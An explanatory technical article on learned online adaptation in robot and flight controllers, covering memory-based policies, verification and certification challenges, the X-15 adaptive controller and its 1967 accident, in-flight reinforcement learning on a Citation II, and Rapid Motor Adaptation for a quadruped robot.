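# Learned online adaptation and the predictability of agent behavior after deployment

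## What adapts during use, and what verification has to show

Learned online adaptation is the ability of a trained controller or software agent to change how it acts while in use. Engineers have built it into walking robots and drones, and language model agents do something similar when they store lessons from earlier tasks. It is useful because training cannot cover every condition, such as each worn motor or icy slope. It also complicates approval, because an adaptive system may respond differently to the same situation a month after it was tested.

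*Symmetry-Guided Memory Augmentation for Efficient Locomotion Learning* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied joint failures, such as a dead joint in the left front leg, on the four-legged ANYmal D robot. Some controllers used only the robot's current sensor readings. When trained on failures in all four legs, they settled on one cautious gait for every fault, with small steps, feet on the ground more of the time and less use of every joint. The robot often stumbled or drifted off its heading. Controllers that also kept a memory of recent readings took normal steps under the same faults, because they could infer from that memory which joint had failed and compensate for it. The lack of memory became a problem when one controller had to handle many faults that look alike in a single reading. A controller without memory, trained only on failures of the left front leg, turned the robot side-on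 to its goal and moved sideways quite competently.

A policy is the function, here a neural network, that turns what a robot or agent observes into what it does. Its weights are the numbers that training sets. A memoryless policy has frozen weights and acts only on the current observation, so it always responds to the same observation in the same way. "Fixed policy" usually means a policy of this kind. An adaptive policy can respond to the same observation differently at different times because its memory, an internal estimate or its weights have changed. Both kinds run in a closed loop with the world, where each action moves the robot and the robot's new position produces the next observation.

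### Training across many simulated bodies

Roboticists usually train such policies by reinforcement learning in simulation. A program puts a simulated robot through a very large number of attempts, scores them with a numerical reward, and nudges the weights toward actions that earned more. No simulator matches the real machine exactly, so roboticists add domain randomization: they vary friction, mass, motor strength and similar quantities at random from one attempt to the next. If μ stands for one random draw of those quantities and r(t) for the reward at step t, training looks for the policy that maximizes

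E over μ of [ expected sum of r(t), given μ ].

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, used the method to teach a robot arm to push a puck to a target. They randomized 95 quantities, including the mass of each arm segment, which ranged from a quarter to four times its normal value. On the real arm, a memoryless policy failed in all 10 trials when trained without randomization and succeeded in 67% of 12 trials when trained with it. Two other policies were also trained with randomization. One had a recurrent network, which carries a running summary of the past from step to step, and succeeded in 89% of 28 trials. The other had a network that received the last eight states and actions, and succeeded in 70% of 20. These are small samples, and in simulation the three randomized policies performed more similarly (83%,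 91% and 87%, respectively). But theory also supports the advantage of memory. Chen, Hu and Jin (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, modeled the simulator as a set of environments with unknown physical parameters, derived bounds on the loss in moving from simulation to reality, and found that policies with memory are important for keeping that loss small.

An example from Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, is small enough to check by hand. A single number x describes the state of the world, the controller adds a push u, and

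x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t), where a is either 1.1 or −1.1.

Left alone, x grows by 10% a step in both cases. The controller has to shrink it toward zero without being given the value of a. A memoryless linear controller sets u(t) = k·x(t), which multiplies x by a + k at each step, so x shrinks only if a + k lies between −1 and 1. That requires a k between −2.1 and −0.1 for a = 1.1, and between 0.1 and 2.1 for a = −1.1, so no single k works for both. But u(t) = −0.21·x(t−1), which uses the previous state and ignores the current one, works in both cases, and in the long run x shrinks by about 15% a step. It works because two successive states carry information about a. If x(t) is roughly a·x(t−1), then x(t−1) is roughly x(t)/a, so a push proportional to x(t−1) can have the right sign for both values of a.

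Domain randomization alone does not guarantee how a policy will perform with any particular sampled body. It optimizes average performance, whereas the older robust control methods that Fujinami and colleagues compare it with are designed for the worst case. A policy can therefore score well on average across the range of bodies and still fall over with one of them.

### Where the change is stored

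Designers can let a system adapt through an internal estimate, through a growing context or through new weights.

A controller with an internal estimate uses its recent sensor record to compute a condition estimate, a few numbers about the terrain or the body, and passes it to the network that chooses actions. Peng and colleagues discuss an explicit version in which a separate module predicts named quantities such as mass and friction. They objected that designers must guess beforehand which quantities will matter, and preferred to let training decide what the memory holds. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) also takes this approach, for a 68-kilogram quadruped whose motors can lose power. The policy learns to use a history of the robot's body sensor readings to reconstruct facts that are directly available only in the simulator. It then adjusts, among other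 things, how often the robot steps.

Context means the record of recent observations and actions, or a set of stored notes, that a policy with frozen weights reads before acting. In-context learning is improvement during use that comes from a growing context. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that solve new tasks this way, without changing any weights. Context and internal estimates overlap, since a recurrent network's running summary can serve as either. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) instead draws the main distinction between systems that adapt through what they read and systems whose weights may change after each new experience. Online reinforcement learning, in which training continues during use, belongs to the second group.

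Where an adaptation is stored also determines how an operator can undo it. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies adaptation by whether it is stored in contextual state, a retained external artifact or neural parameters, and links how long the learning persists to where it is stored. If the adaptation is held in a short sensor record, clearing that record restores the approved system immediately. A file of notes survives a restart unless someone deletes it. New weights remain until someone restores the old ones from a saved copy.

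### One fixed function and a larger state

Adaptation with frozen weights is less mysterious than it sounds. After training, the policy is still a single fixed function,

a = f(observation, history),

where a now stands for the action. The same observation with the same history gives the same action, or the same odds of each action if the policy has randomness built in. Only the history varies. So the thing to verify is a combined system whose state has two parts, the state of the world and the state of the memory. Each step updates both: the action changes the world, and the latest observation and action enter the memory. Fujinami and colleagues carry this out literally. They stack the last several states into one long vector and apply the usual test for stability to the long vector.

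The number of cases a verifier must check grows exponentially with the number of past readings a policy uses. If a sensor can return 10 different readings, a memoryless policy has 10 cases, a policy that reads the last five readings has 100,000, and one that reads the last fifty has 10^50. Real sensors return continuous values, so verifiers use methods other than enumeration, but the problem grows just as steeply for those methods.

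Most of those 100,000 sequences could never occur. A robot does not stand, lie on its back and stand again within three hundredths of a second. A feasible history is a sequence of observations and actions that the policy could really produce in its environment, and only feasible histories matter for safety. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) therefore defines a violation as a case where, for the current observation, at least one feasible memory state leads to an unsafe action. It is hard to tell which memory states are feasible. Common tools put an upper and a lower limit on each number in the memory separately, which lets in combinations that no real run would produce. They may then report violations that cannot happen, or reach no verdict. Another approach copies the network once for every time step and checks the copies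 as one large network. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) notes that the computation this requires grows exponentially with the number of steps. It also proves that measuring exactly how much of the feasible memory leads to a violation is #P-hard, so no efficient method is known.

Weight updates fit the same scheme in principle. The rule that changes the weights is fixed, so the weights can count as part of the state, along with the world and the memory. But in practice there may be millions of weights, and a proof about the policy has to hold for every combination of values the rule can produce.

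### What each kind of verification assumes about the world

Verifying a system means showing, by proof or statistics, that a stated property holds for a stated set of situations. Verification methods differ mainly in how they describe those situations.

Testing is the least demanding approach. An engineer runs the system, on hardware or in a simulator, and watches for failures. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) covers programs that deliberately search for failures, including some that look for the most likely one. Finding a failure proves that the system can fail, at least in the simulator, but a search that finds none proves little. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) notes that simulations from sampled starting states cannot establish that no run will end in a collision.

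Engineers can use test runs to put a statistical bound on how often an agent fails. If a robot completes 300 independent runs without a fall, an engineer can state with 95% confidence that it falls in at most about 1% of runs. This bound applies only to runs drawn from the same conditions as the 300. An adaptive policy's memory makes each moment in a run depend on the ones before it, so each whole run counts as one sample, even if it contains ten thousand time steps.

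Reachable-set computation follows every possible state at once. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) starts from a set of initial states, computes a set containing every state the closed loop could enter one step later, and repeats. If none of these sets touches a forbidden region within the chosen number of steps, the system is safe for that long. The exact sets are infeasible to compute for neural controllers, so the method computes larger sets that enclose them, and its success depends on how much larger they are.

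The one-number system above shows why. Let a be 1.1, let the memoryless controller use k = −0.6, and add a disturbance of at most 0.1 in either direction at each step. From a start anywhere between −1 and 1, the state halves and then moves by at most 0.1, so it stays within 0.6 of zero after one step, 0.4 after two and 0.3 after three. A careless calculation would allow any push between −0.6 and 0.6 at any state in the first step. Its bound on the distance from zero would be 1.8 after one step and 3.16 after two, which suggests that the state might grow without limit. Everett and colleagues avoid this by keeping track of which push goes with which state. For a policy with memory, the calculation must also track how the push depends on every past observation the policy reads.

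Stability proofs can cover unlimited time. They rely on a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is positive everywhere except at the target state and falls at every step, much as a swinging pendulum loses energy. In the example without the disturbance, x² is a Lyapunov function because it drops to a quarter of its value at each step. Barrier functions are similar, but show that a system that starts inside a safe region never leaves it. A checked statement of either kind is called a certificate. For complicated robots, engineers often have to learn the function from data, which, as Marzari and colleagues observe, gives them another neural network to verify.

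Reachable sets and stability proofs both need a model of the world. Everett and colleagues assume known equations of motion and noise within known limits. Wang and colleagues need differential equations for the physical process, handle only networks without memory, and tested their tool on systems with at most 12 state variables. Many tools need no model of motion because they check single decisions, for example that a robot with an obstacle straight ahead never chooses "forward", whatever the sensor noise. But small errors can add up to a crash even when every decision passes. Marzari and colleagues found that most existing methods check single decisions and disregard memory, and that those which follow the closed loop mostly assume its dynamics are known. They list the mismatch between model and reality as an open problem for the whole field, so it also affects policies that don't adapt.

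### Measuring change since approval

An operator who cannot repeat the whole verification can at least measure how far a system has moved. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a statistic for language-model systems that receive frequent updates: give two successive versions the same requests and count how often the outcomes differ. With the approved system in place of the earlier version, the formula for behavioral drift becomes

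D = Pr[ g_0(x) ≠ g_t(x) ].

Here x is a situation from a reference set, g_0(x) is the action the system took in that situation at approval, and g_t(x) is the action it takes with its memory or weights at time t. If 12 actions out of 400 have changed, D is 12/400, or 3%. If the 400 situations are a random sample of those the system meets in use, the sampling error is a little under two percentage points either way.

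Abbas and colleagues stress that a nonzero value of this statistic is not in itself a failure, since the new outcome may be better. A robot with a broken leg, for example, should move differently. A low value does not mean the system is safe, either. Eleven of the 12 changes might be shorter steps on gravel, while the other is a robot that no longer stops at the top of a staircase. Somebody has to look at the changed cases and sort them by severity. The statistic suits discrete choices such as "answer" or "escalate to a human", but it misses changes in an answer's content if the type of outcome stays the same. For motor commands, which almost never repeat exactly, the engineer has to decide how large a difference counts as a change.

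D also describes only the policy, not the closed loop. For a memoryless policy, D is always zero, even when a broken leg changes how the robot moves.

### Two positions

One view is that adaptation makes a system harder to verify, because every history the policy can read is another situation to check. Most existing tools cannot account for histories. Approval tests cover at most a sample of them, and months of use will produce others. On this view, a safety-critical machine should have a memoryless policy unless there is a strong reason against it.

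The opposing position relies on the fact that a guarantee for a memoryless policy holds only for the body and terrain in the model used to prove it. If a motor burns out, the guarantee no longer applies, but an adaptive policy may keep working. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) locked one knee of a four-legged robot, and it kept walking on the other three legs, though training had not included that fault. However, such a test does not prove anything about how the policy will handle the next fault.

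Further calculations on the one-number system partly support each position. The table compares the memoryless controller with k = −0.6 and the controller with one step of memory, without disturbances. The entries are long-run factors. If the factor is below 1, x shrinks, and if it is above 1, x grows.

| Value of a | Memoryless, u(t) = −0.6·x(t) | One step of memory, u(t) = −0.21·x(t−1) |
|---|---|---|
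| 1.1 throughout | 0.50 per step | 0.85 per step |
| −1.1 throughout | 1.70 per step | 0.85 per step |
| 1.3 throughout | 0.70 per step | 1.11 per step |
| alternates between 1.1 and −1.1 | 0.85 per two steps | 1.60 per two steps |

For constant a, the memoryless controller is stable when a lies between −0.4 and 1.6, and the controller with memory is stable when a lies between −1.21 and 1.21. Adding memory therefore makes the system stable at a = −1.1, which no memoryless controller can handle together with a = 1.1, but unstable at a = 1.3. The last row shows a problem for adaptation. The controller with memory can handle either value of a if it stays constant, but when a flips at every step, the previous state indicates the wrong value and the controller pushes the wrong way. A proof that treats each body separately would miss this failure.

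Much of the disagreement is therefore about which bodies and terrains a guarantee has to cover, and how fast they may change during use. A memoryless policy is easier to verify and performs almost as well when the machine's condition stays within a narrow, well-measured range. But if parts can fail, a fair comparison has to hold the memoryless and adaptive policies to the same list of failures, not just show that the memoryless one is safe while nothing is broken.

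## The X-15's adaptive flight controller and the verification of its successors

NASA's X-15 program in the 1960s comes close to a fair comparison of this kind, because two of its three aircraft had conventional controllers and the third had an adaptive one. The X-15 was a single-seat rocket airplane that could reach six times the speed of sound and an altitude above 350,000 feet. A B-52 bomber carried it to about 45,000 feet and released it. The X-15 then climbed under rocket power and glided back to land, usually within about 12 minutes.

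On such a flight the airplane climbed from dense air into a near vacuum and then returned. A small movement of the tail surfaces turns the airplane sharply at low altitude but has almost no effect near the top of the climb, where small rockets have to steer it instead. On the first two aircraft, pilots could select how strongly the stabilizing system responded. The third, the X-15-3, carried the MH-96, a Minneapolis-Honeywell controller that made this adjustment automatically.

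### How the MH-96 set its own gain

The pilot's stick commanded a rate of rotation. A simple model turned that command into the smooth response the airplane ought to show, gyroscopes measured the actual rotation, and the controller moved the tail in proportion to the difference:

tail deflection = K · (desired rate − measured rate).

K is the gain. Suppose that each degree of tail deflection eventually produces b degrees per second of rotation. Then the rotation settles at

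measured rate = [bK / (1 + bK)] · desired rate.

If bK is 20, the airplane reaches 95% of the desired rate. If thinner air halves b, it still reaches 91%. A high gain therefore makes the airplane respond nearly the same way over a wide range of conditions. But the tail takes time to move, so each correction arrives late. If the gain is too high, the corrections overshoot and the airplane starts to oscillate.

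The critical gain is the gain at which an oscillation neither dies out nor grows. In a real aircraft, an unstable oscillation often grows until the control surfaces reach their maximum speed or travel, then becomes a limit cycle, an oscillation that sustains itself at a steady size.

The MH-96 used a very small limit cycle as a measuring device. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), it raised the gain until the system began to oscillate, then adjusted it to keep the oscillation below a preset size. Dydek (2007), in *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System*, rebuilt the controller in simulation and wrote the test as

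y = |filtered controller output| − threshold,

where the filter passes only the frequencies at which instability would appear. The gain rises slowly while y is negative and drops quickly when y is positive, always within fixed upper and lower limits. The MH-96 contained no neural network, but it was an adaptive policy, with the current value of K as its memory.

### Benefits and known faults

The design appealed to engineers because it needed neither airspeed measurements nor accurate aerodynamic data. After 65 flights, NASA concluded that the airplane's response had been nearly constant in essentially all aerodynamic conditions. Technicians added and removed wingtip pods, and once coated one side of the horizontal tail with half an inch of experimental heat-resistant material, but these changes didn't affect how the airplane handled. In a simulator, engineers changed the airplane's stability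 until nobody could fly it unaided, but it still handled acceptably with the MH-96.

Pilots nonetheless gave the adaptive and conventional systems similar ratings in most phases of flight, with a clear exception in very thin air. During re-entry, the MH-96's high gain damped out the airplane's swaying before the air thickened, while with the conventional system the swaying often persisted. Neither result shows the best that adaptation could do, because the adaptive systems NASA flew were experimental or prototype units, according to Thompson and Welsh's *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*.

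The gain was also usually away from its critical value. Abrupt stick movements, turbulence and electrical noise produced signals at the frequencies the gain computer measured, so the computer cut the gain even when nothing was unstable. On one flight, noise degraded the system so badly that the pilot switched to manual control of the steering rockets. In near vacuum, the gain climbed to its maximum. The critical gain fell as the airplane descended into thicker air, but play in the mechanical linkage absorbed the small oscillation that should have triggered a gain reduction, so the gain stayed too high until a larger disturbance took up the slack.

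Large commands could make this worse. The tail surfaces could move no faster than 26 degrees per second, so they lagged behind any command that required more, and the lag was destabilizing. A large command also saturated the electronics and masked the frequencies the gain computer relied on, so the gain rose when it should have fallen. The same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so an oscillation in pitch could use up all the available movement. On two flights, this made the airplane briefly uncontrollable in roll.

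A verifier would therefore have had to consider air density and gain together. A normal descent could produce a dangerous combination, a high-altitude gain in low-altitude air, that tests using only the proper gain for each altitude would have missed.

### The flight of 15 November 1967

*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) reconstructs the X-15-3's last flight almost second by second. Major Michael Adams separated from the B-52 with all systems working normally. One minute later, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experimental probe in the right wingtip pod began to arc. The electrical disturbance lasted nearly three minutes and added noise to all the data the airplane was sending to the ground.

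Adams soon reported that the warning lights for his flight-data computer and instruments had come on. He then switched his main attitude display to a precision mode and rocked the wings for an experiment, as planned, but exceeded the specified bank angles. The nose began to drift slowly to the right. About two and a half minutes into the flight, he reported that he had lost the pitch and roll dampers, which suppress unwanted rotation, and a ground controller replied that he was "looking real good."

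The airplane passed its highest point, roughly 260,000 feet, and Adams took direct control of the steering rockets with a separate stick, but the drift continued. According to Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, the airplane had been pointing 15 degrees off course at its peak and was pointing at right angles to its path when it began its descent. Adams called the controls "squirrelly." Just under four minutes after launch, he reported a spin.

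After three turns, the airplane came out of the spin into a 45-degree inverted dive at about 118,000 feet and 4.7 times the speed of sound. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 entered a limit cycle that drove the tail surfaces back and forth through their full travel at maximum speed. The oscillation continued for 17 seconds, until the airplane began to break up, and Adams died in the accident.

### The dispute over cause

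Control engineers have often treated the crash as a lesson about adaptation. Dydek cites it as an example of the disastrous consequences of using early adaptive controllers without proof that they were stable. The end of the flight supports this reading. NASA reported in 1971 that the saturation problem appeared right after the spin and removed damping and effective control, and that the airplane's motions then continued until the forces exceeded its structural limits.

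NASA re-examined the accident decades later. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) notes that it was the only aerospace flight accident in which a crew member had died aboard a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system, and aims to settle the remaining questions. A companion paper, *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014), gives a wider explanation that includes failures of electrical power, flight control and instruments, and oversights in the design of the pilot's displays.

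Barshi and colleagues trace the chain of events back to management, which had not required environmental tests of experimental equipment before its installation. Adams had one attitude instrument with two modes, and his later steering inputs suggest that he mistook one mode for the other. He had no backup source of reliable information at high altitude. Ground controllers, who could see erratic data and had heard his reports, could very likely have saved the flight by aborting it. The accident board speculated that Adams was prone to spatial disorientation, but Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation impaired him during the climb or the experimental maneuvers.

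Barshi and colleagues attribute the airplane's destruction to the loads from the MH-96's limit cycle. They think Adams would probably have prevented the oscillation if he had switched the system off when he took manual control, as the procedure required. They also note that the MH-96's design let a fault in the controller interfere with the pilot's own control. The MH-96 turned the steering rockets on and off according to its gain, and electrical noise was known to lower the gain. That may be why the rockets worked only intermittently while Adams was rocking the wings.

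The electrical fault, the displays and the ground controllers' silence led a sound airplane into a spin. It recovered from the spin but was lost in the dive that followed because the MH-96 flight controller oscillated. A proof that the MH-96 was stable would not have prevented the pilot from misreading the display. It could have ruled out the final oscillation, but only if it had covered the case where the control surfaces were already moving at their maximum speed.

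### A modern adaptive controller in the same airplane

Dydek and colleagues simulated the X-15 with two controllers, a reconstruction of the MH-96 and a modern adaptive design. They modeled the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface, 80 seconds into the flight. With the reconstructed MH-96, the simulated airplane drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the peak, spun, and showed a limit cycle. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing rocking or the recovery from the spin.

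The modern controller starts from a conventional one that engineers designed for ten points along the planned flight. An adaptive part adds corrections when the airplane departs from the behavior of a reference model. Its designers know how far each surface can travel, so they can calculate how much of the error comes from a surface that has reached its limit. The controller adapts only to what remains:

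e_u = e − e_Δ.

Here e is the total error and e_Δ is the part due to saturation. The update rule also keeps the adjustable numbers below a fixed bound. In the simulated failure, this controller kept the airplane on course, with performance close to that of an undamaged flight, although the control surfaces spent long periods at or near their limits. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) describes a version of the design that also combines adaptation with settings prepared for different flight conditions.

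The simulation by Dydek and colleagues is too limited to support their conclusion that every X-15 flight would have ended safely with modern controllers. It assumed the 80% loss and replaced a pilot who had faulty instruments with a program that followed the planned speed and altitude. It limited how far the control surfaces could move, whereas the real ones had also reached their maximum speed. The modern controller also received more measurements than the MH-96 and had a better conventional controller underneath, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a better adaptation rule.

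The modern controller is proven stable after any partial loss of a control surface, but only for a linear model of the airplane, in which responses are proportional to inputs. Dydek found that this stability did not hold in the full nonlinear simulation. Engineers normally measure how much safety is left with a gain margin (how far the gain could rise before instability) and a phase margin (how much extra lag the system could tolerate). Those measures apply to linear systems, so they work for an adaptive controller only once its parameters have settled. Dydek instead simulated a hard maneuver repeatedly with increasing damage, delay or structural flexing, and recorded the level at which the airplane failed. The result is a useful measurement for one maneuver from one starting condition.

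### Why certification rules do not fit

NASA took up the problem again in the 2000s with a modified F-15 fighter. Its neural networks changed their weights in flight, and researchers simulated damage, such as a tail surface stuck in one position, to see whether learning would restore the airplane's handling. In 2008 the NASA researcher Stephen Jacklin listed the remaining obstacles to certifying such controllers. *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) summarizes them: undefined specifications, difficulty in proving stability, simulations that left out nonlinear effects, a lack of effective monitoring tools, and no certification plan that dealt with robustness. The paper adds that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified no adaptive flight control system for use in national airspace.

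In the FAA-sponsored study *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016) assessed an example flight controller against DO-178C, the industry standard for aircraft software, and its predecessor. NASA and Honeywell carried out the work, and the report is not FAA policy. Under the standard, a developer writes requirements, traces each one through design and code, and tests the finished program against results stated in advance. This process assumes that someone can specify and predict correct behavior before the system enters service. The table lists the objectives most affected when the function changes in flight.

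| Objective in the standard | Why adaptation makes it harder |
|---|---|
| Tests show that the program meets its requirements and tolerates abnormal inputs | The tests would have to cover every input in combination with every learned state |
| Test procedures contain the correct expected results | The right output depends on what the system has learned and whether learning has settled |
| Tests exercise the full structure of the code | Exercising every branch does not exercise every learned state |
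| The program stays within its computer's time and memory | The worst case varies with the learned state |
| Every function in the code traces back to a requirement | Reviewers cannot easily show that the trace covers all the behavior learning may produce |

The MH-96's basic rule multiplies an error by K. A program that does this has a single path, so one test is enough to cover the code's structure. But that test tries only one value of K, and the airplane's stability depends on K, which can take infinitely many values even within a narrow range.

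Wilkinson and colleagues describe these objectives as difficult but not impossible to meet, and identify others that adaptation might not affect, such as following coding standards. They also note that their example controller is deterministic if its starting conditions, including everything it has learned, are fully known. In service, however, what the controller has learned is not known in advance.

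The report proposes relying less on tests and more on mathematical analysis and simulation. Designers would confine each learned number to a range in which they had shown the aircraft to be stable, allow adaptation only under stated conditions, and add monitors that switch to a fallback if learning leaves the range. The report warns that a safe range and a fallback may both be infeasible for controllers that adjust their own control settings directly. Testers would also need to sort the infinitely many learned states into a manageable number of groups that behave alike, and to measure how much of the range of possible states they had covered. According to the report, no techniques for doing either were known in 2016.

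### Gain scheduling

The accepted alternative is gain scheduling. Before the aircraft enters service, engineers choose and test the controller's settings at many points across the flight range, defined for example by speed and altitude. In flight, the computer reads the current conditions from the sensors and looks up the settings in a table. In the earlier example, engineers would measure b at each point and store a K that keeps bK near 20.

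A gain-scheduled controller of this kind is a memoryless policy, even though its gain varies during a flight. Wilkinson and colleagues left it out of their analysis on the grounds that engineers can verify its few predetermined settings by standard methods. They add that adaptation may bring no benefit where engineers already know the aircraft's behavior well across its whole range.

Scheduling gives up the two things that made the MH-96 attractive, because engineers need good aerodynamic data to fill the table and the table does not change when the aircraft does. If a tail surface loses half its effectiveness, b halves but K stays the same. Engineers also have to check the transitions between points, because tests at separate points reveal little about a rapid passage from one to another.

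### Reinforcement learning on a Citation II

Konatala and colleagues tested a controller that learns in flight on a Cessna Citation II, a business jet that Delft University of Technology and the Netherlands Aerospace Center operate for research. They describe the flights as the first demonstration of online reinforcement learning for automatic control of an aircraft in the European category for large airplanes. The controller only had to make the airplane pitch or roll at a commanded rate.

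It began each trial without a model of the airplane. For about the first 20 seconds it moved the control surfaces in a set pattern and fitted a local model to the response:

Δx(t+1) = F·Δx(t) + G·Δδ(t).

Δx is the latest change in the airplane's motion, Δδ is the latest change in the control surfaces, and F and G are tables of numbers that the controller estimated from its sensor data and updated up to 1,000 times a second. From the model and the observed errors, the controller learned to estimate a weighted sum of future tracking errors and control movements, and it chose each new movement to lower that sum. A discount factor of 0.4 gave errors and movements three steps ahead a weight of 0.4³, or about 6%. The researchers froze the model and the controller after training in the first successful trial, but in most later trials both kept changing to the end.

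Before the flights, the researchers used a search program to look for the combination of errors in balance, inertia and aerodynamics (up to 10% for most quantities) that most degraded the tracking, and they retuned the controller for the worst case it found. They compared the generated flight code with the original design and tested the connections to sensors and actuators in the parked airplane. They had to skip a planned simulation with the flight hardware because no suitable aircraft model was available. In the air, the controller acted through an experimental fly-by-wire system that had already passed certification, and engineers monitored the controller's data live.

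The researchers also borrowed from gain scheduling. In simulation, the controller tracked commands less well at low speed than at high speed, so they made the weight on tracking errors depend on dynamic pressure, the pressure of the oncoming air on the airplane. They used this schedule in flight.

Konatala and colleagues list 36 trials from three campaigns and mark seven as failures: four of eight in November 2022, one of 13 in August 2023 and two of 15 in December 2023. In two of the 2022 failures, the fitted model had parameters of the wrong sign, and in one of those the controller's commands were reversed. Limiting the allowed range of G, as Wilkinson and colleagues recommend, could catch such an error but would require some prior knowledge of the airplane. In the later campaigns, the continuously learning controller gave similar results in repeated trials, including those with the landing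 gear down or the flaps extended by 15 degrees.

In the last campaign, the controller failed only in the hardest test, in both trials. After it had started learning, the pilots extended the flaps to 15 degrees, then to 40, and then retracted them. It worked in all three trials that stopped at 15 degrees, and in two others that began with the flaps at 40, though with slight oscillation. The researchers list adaptability to configuration changes among the requirements they validated, but these results support that only for moderate changes during learning.

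The researchers did not check four of the 15 design requirements: turbulence and wind, the speed and overshoot of the response, handling qualities, and tolerance of an engine failure. They had built the controller to help aircraft survive unforeseen faults, but a flap movement that the pilots choose and time themselves is a much milder test than a sudden failure.

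## Rapid Motor Adaptation: a walking robot that estimates its terrain and load

The MH-96 stored everything it had learned about the air in one number, its gain. Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), a method for legged robots, stores eight numbers, which a neural network computes. In *RMA* (2021), Kumar, Fu and colleagues trained the method entirely in simulation and then ran it on the A1, a 12-kilogram four-legged robot made by Unitree with three motors in each leg. The robot had no camera, so it had to infer from the movement of its own legs whether it was walking on concrete or oil and whether it was carrying a load. The networks' weights stay frozen during use, and only the eight numbers change.

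### Training in two phases

A simulator has access to facts that a real robot cannot measure. RMA uses 17 of them: three numbers for the mass of the load and its position, 12 for the strength of the motors, one for friction and one for the height of the ground under the feet. In the first phase of training, an encoder μ compresses this list, e, into eight numbers, z, and a base policy π uses them to choose the action:

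z(t) = μ(e(t))

a(t) = π(x(t), a(t−1), z(t)).

The state x has 30 entries: the angle and speed of each of the 12 joints, the tilt of the body in two directions, and whether each foot is touching the ground. The action a is a target angle for each joint. A simple controller on the robot converts the difference between each joint's target and actual angles into torque.

Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the base policy together, so the eight numbers come to hold whatever helps the robot walk. Nobody assigns them a meaning, and roboticists call such an estimate latent. The reward favored forward speed up to 0.35 meters per second and penalized sideways drift, wasted work, jerky motion and hard footfalls. When the full penalties applied from the start, the robot learned to stand still, so the researchers began with small penalties and raised them gradually. This training phase took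 1.2 billion simulated steps, about a day on a desktop computer.

A real robot cannot run the resulting policy, because no instrument supplies e. The second phase therefore trains an adaptation module φ to estimate z from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second:

ẑ(t) = φ(x(t−50), a(t−50), …, x(t−1), a(t−1)).

This is possible because a joint seldom moves exactly as commanded, and the difference depends on the load, the ground and the motors. The simulator provides the correct z, so the module is trained to reduce the squared error between ẑ and z. During this phase, the researchers ran the base policy on the module's own estimates. These were useless at first, so the robot stumbled, and the training data included those stumbles labeled with the correct z. If the base policy had used the correct z, the data would have contained only good walking.

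On the robot, the base policy acts 100 times a second and the module updates its estimate 10 times a second, so the policy uses each estimate for about ten actions. The two run without a shared clock to synchronize them. Kumar and colleagues also tried a single network that read the whole history and chose actions directly. It walked unnaturally in simulation, and the robot's computer could run it only 10 times a second.

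### Results in simulation and on real ground

In training, the friction coefficient ranged from 0.05 to 4.5 (rubber on concrete is about 1), the payload from 0 to 6 kilograms, and motor strength from 90% to 110% of normal. The simulated tests widened these ranges to 0.04–6.0 for friction, 0–7 kilograms for payload, and 88–122% for motor strength. Conditions also changed more often in the tests, on average once a second instead of once every 2.5 seconds. Most of each test range still lies inside the training range, so the tests required only modest extrapolation.

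| Policy | Success in simulated tests |
|---|---|
| Base policy given the true z | 76.2% |
| RMA | 73.5% |
| Policy trained with domain randomization and no estimate | 62.4% |
| Policy given direct estimates of the 17 quantities | 56.5% |
| RMA's base policy without the adaptation module | 52.1% |
| Policy whose z is tuned offline from 40,000 steps of trial runs | 41.7% |

Each figure averages three separately trained policies with 1,000 episodes each. Estimating z instead of knowing it lowered RMA's success rate by less than three percentage points, and RMA still did 11 points better than domain randomization alone. But the robot failed in almost a quarter of the runs even with the true z, so better estimation could not have prevented most of RMA's failures. Without its adaptation module (fifth row), the base policy did worse than a policy that had never had an estimate, which suggests that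 it had come to depend on one.

With RMA, the real robot carried up to 12 kilograms with a high success rate. That load equals the robot's own weight and is twice the heaviest load in training. Under the manufacturer's controller, the robot began to sag at about 8 kilograms. With RMA's base policy but no adaptation module, it rarely fell under such loads, but it also stopped moving forward. With the module, the robot stepped down 15 centimeters in 80% of trials and crossed a foam mattress in every trial. These indoor figures come from only five trials per method.

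Outdoors, the robot crossed sand, mud and tall grass without a failure, and succeeded in 80% of trials on piles of cement and pebbles. It walked down the stairs of a hiking trail in 70% of trials, although it had not been trained on stairs. Kumar and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to larger disturbances, such as a sudden drop on stairs or rocks that block several legs at once, and recommend adding vision. Without vision, the robot relies on an estimate from its past motion, which cannot include a step it hasn't reached yet.

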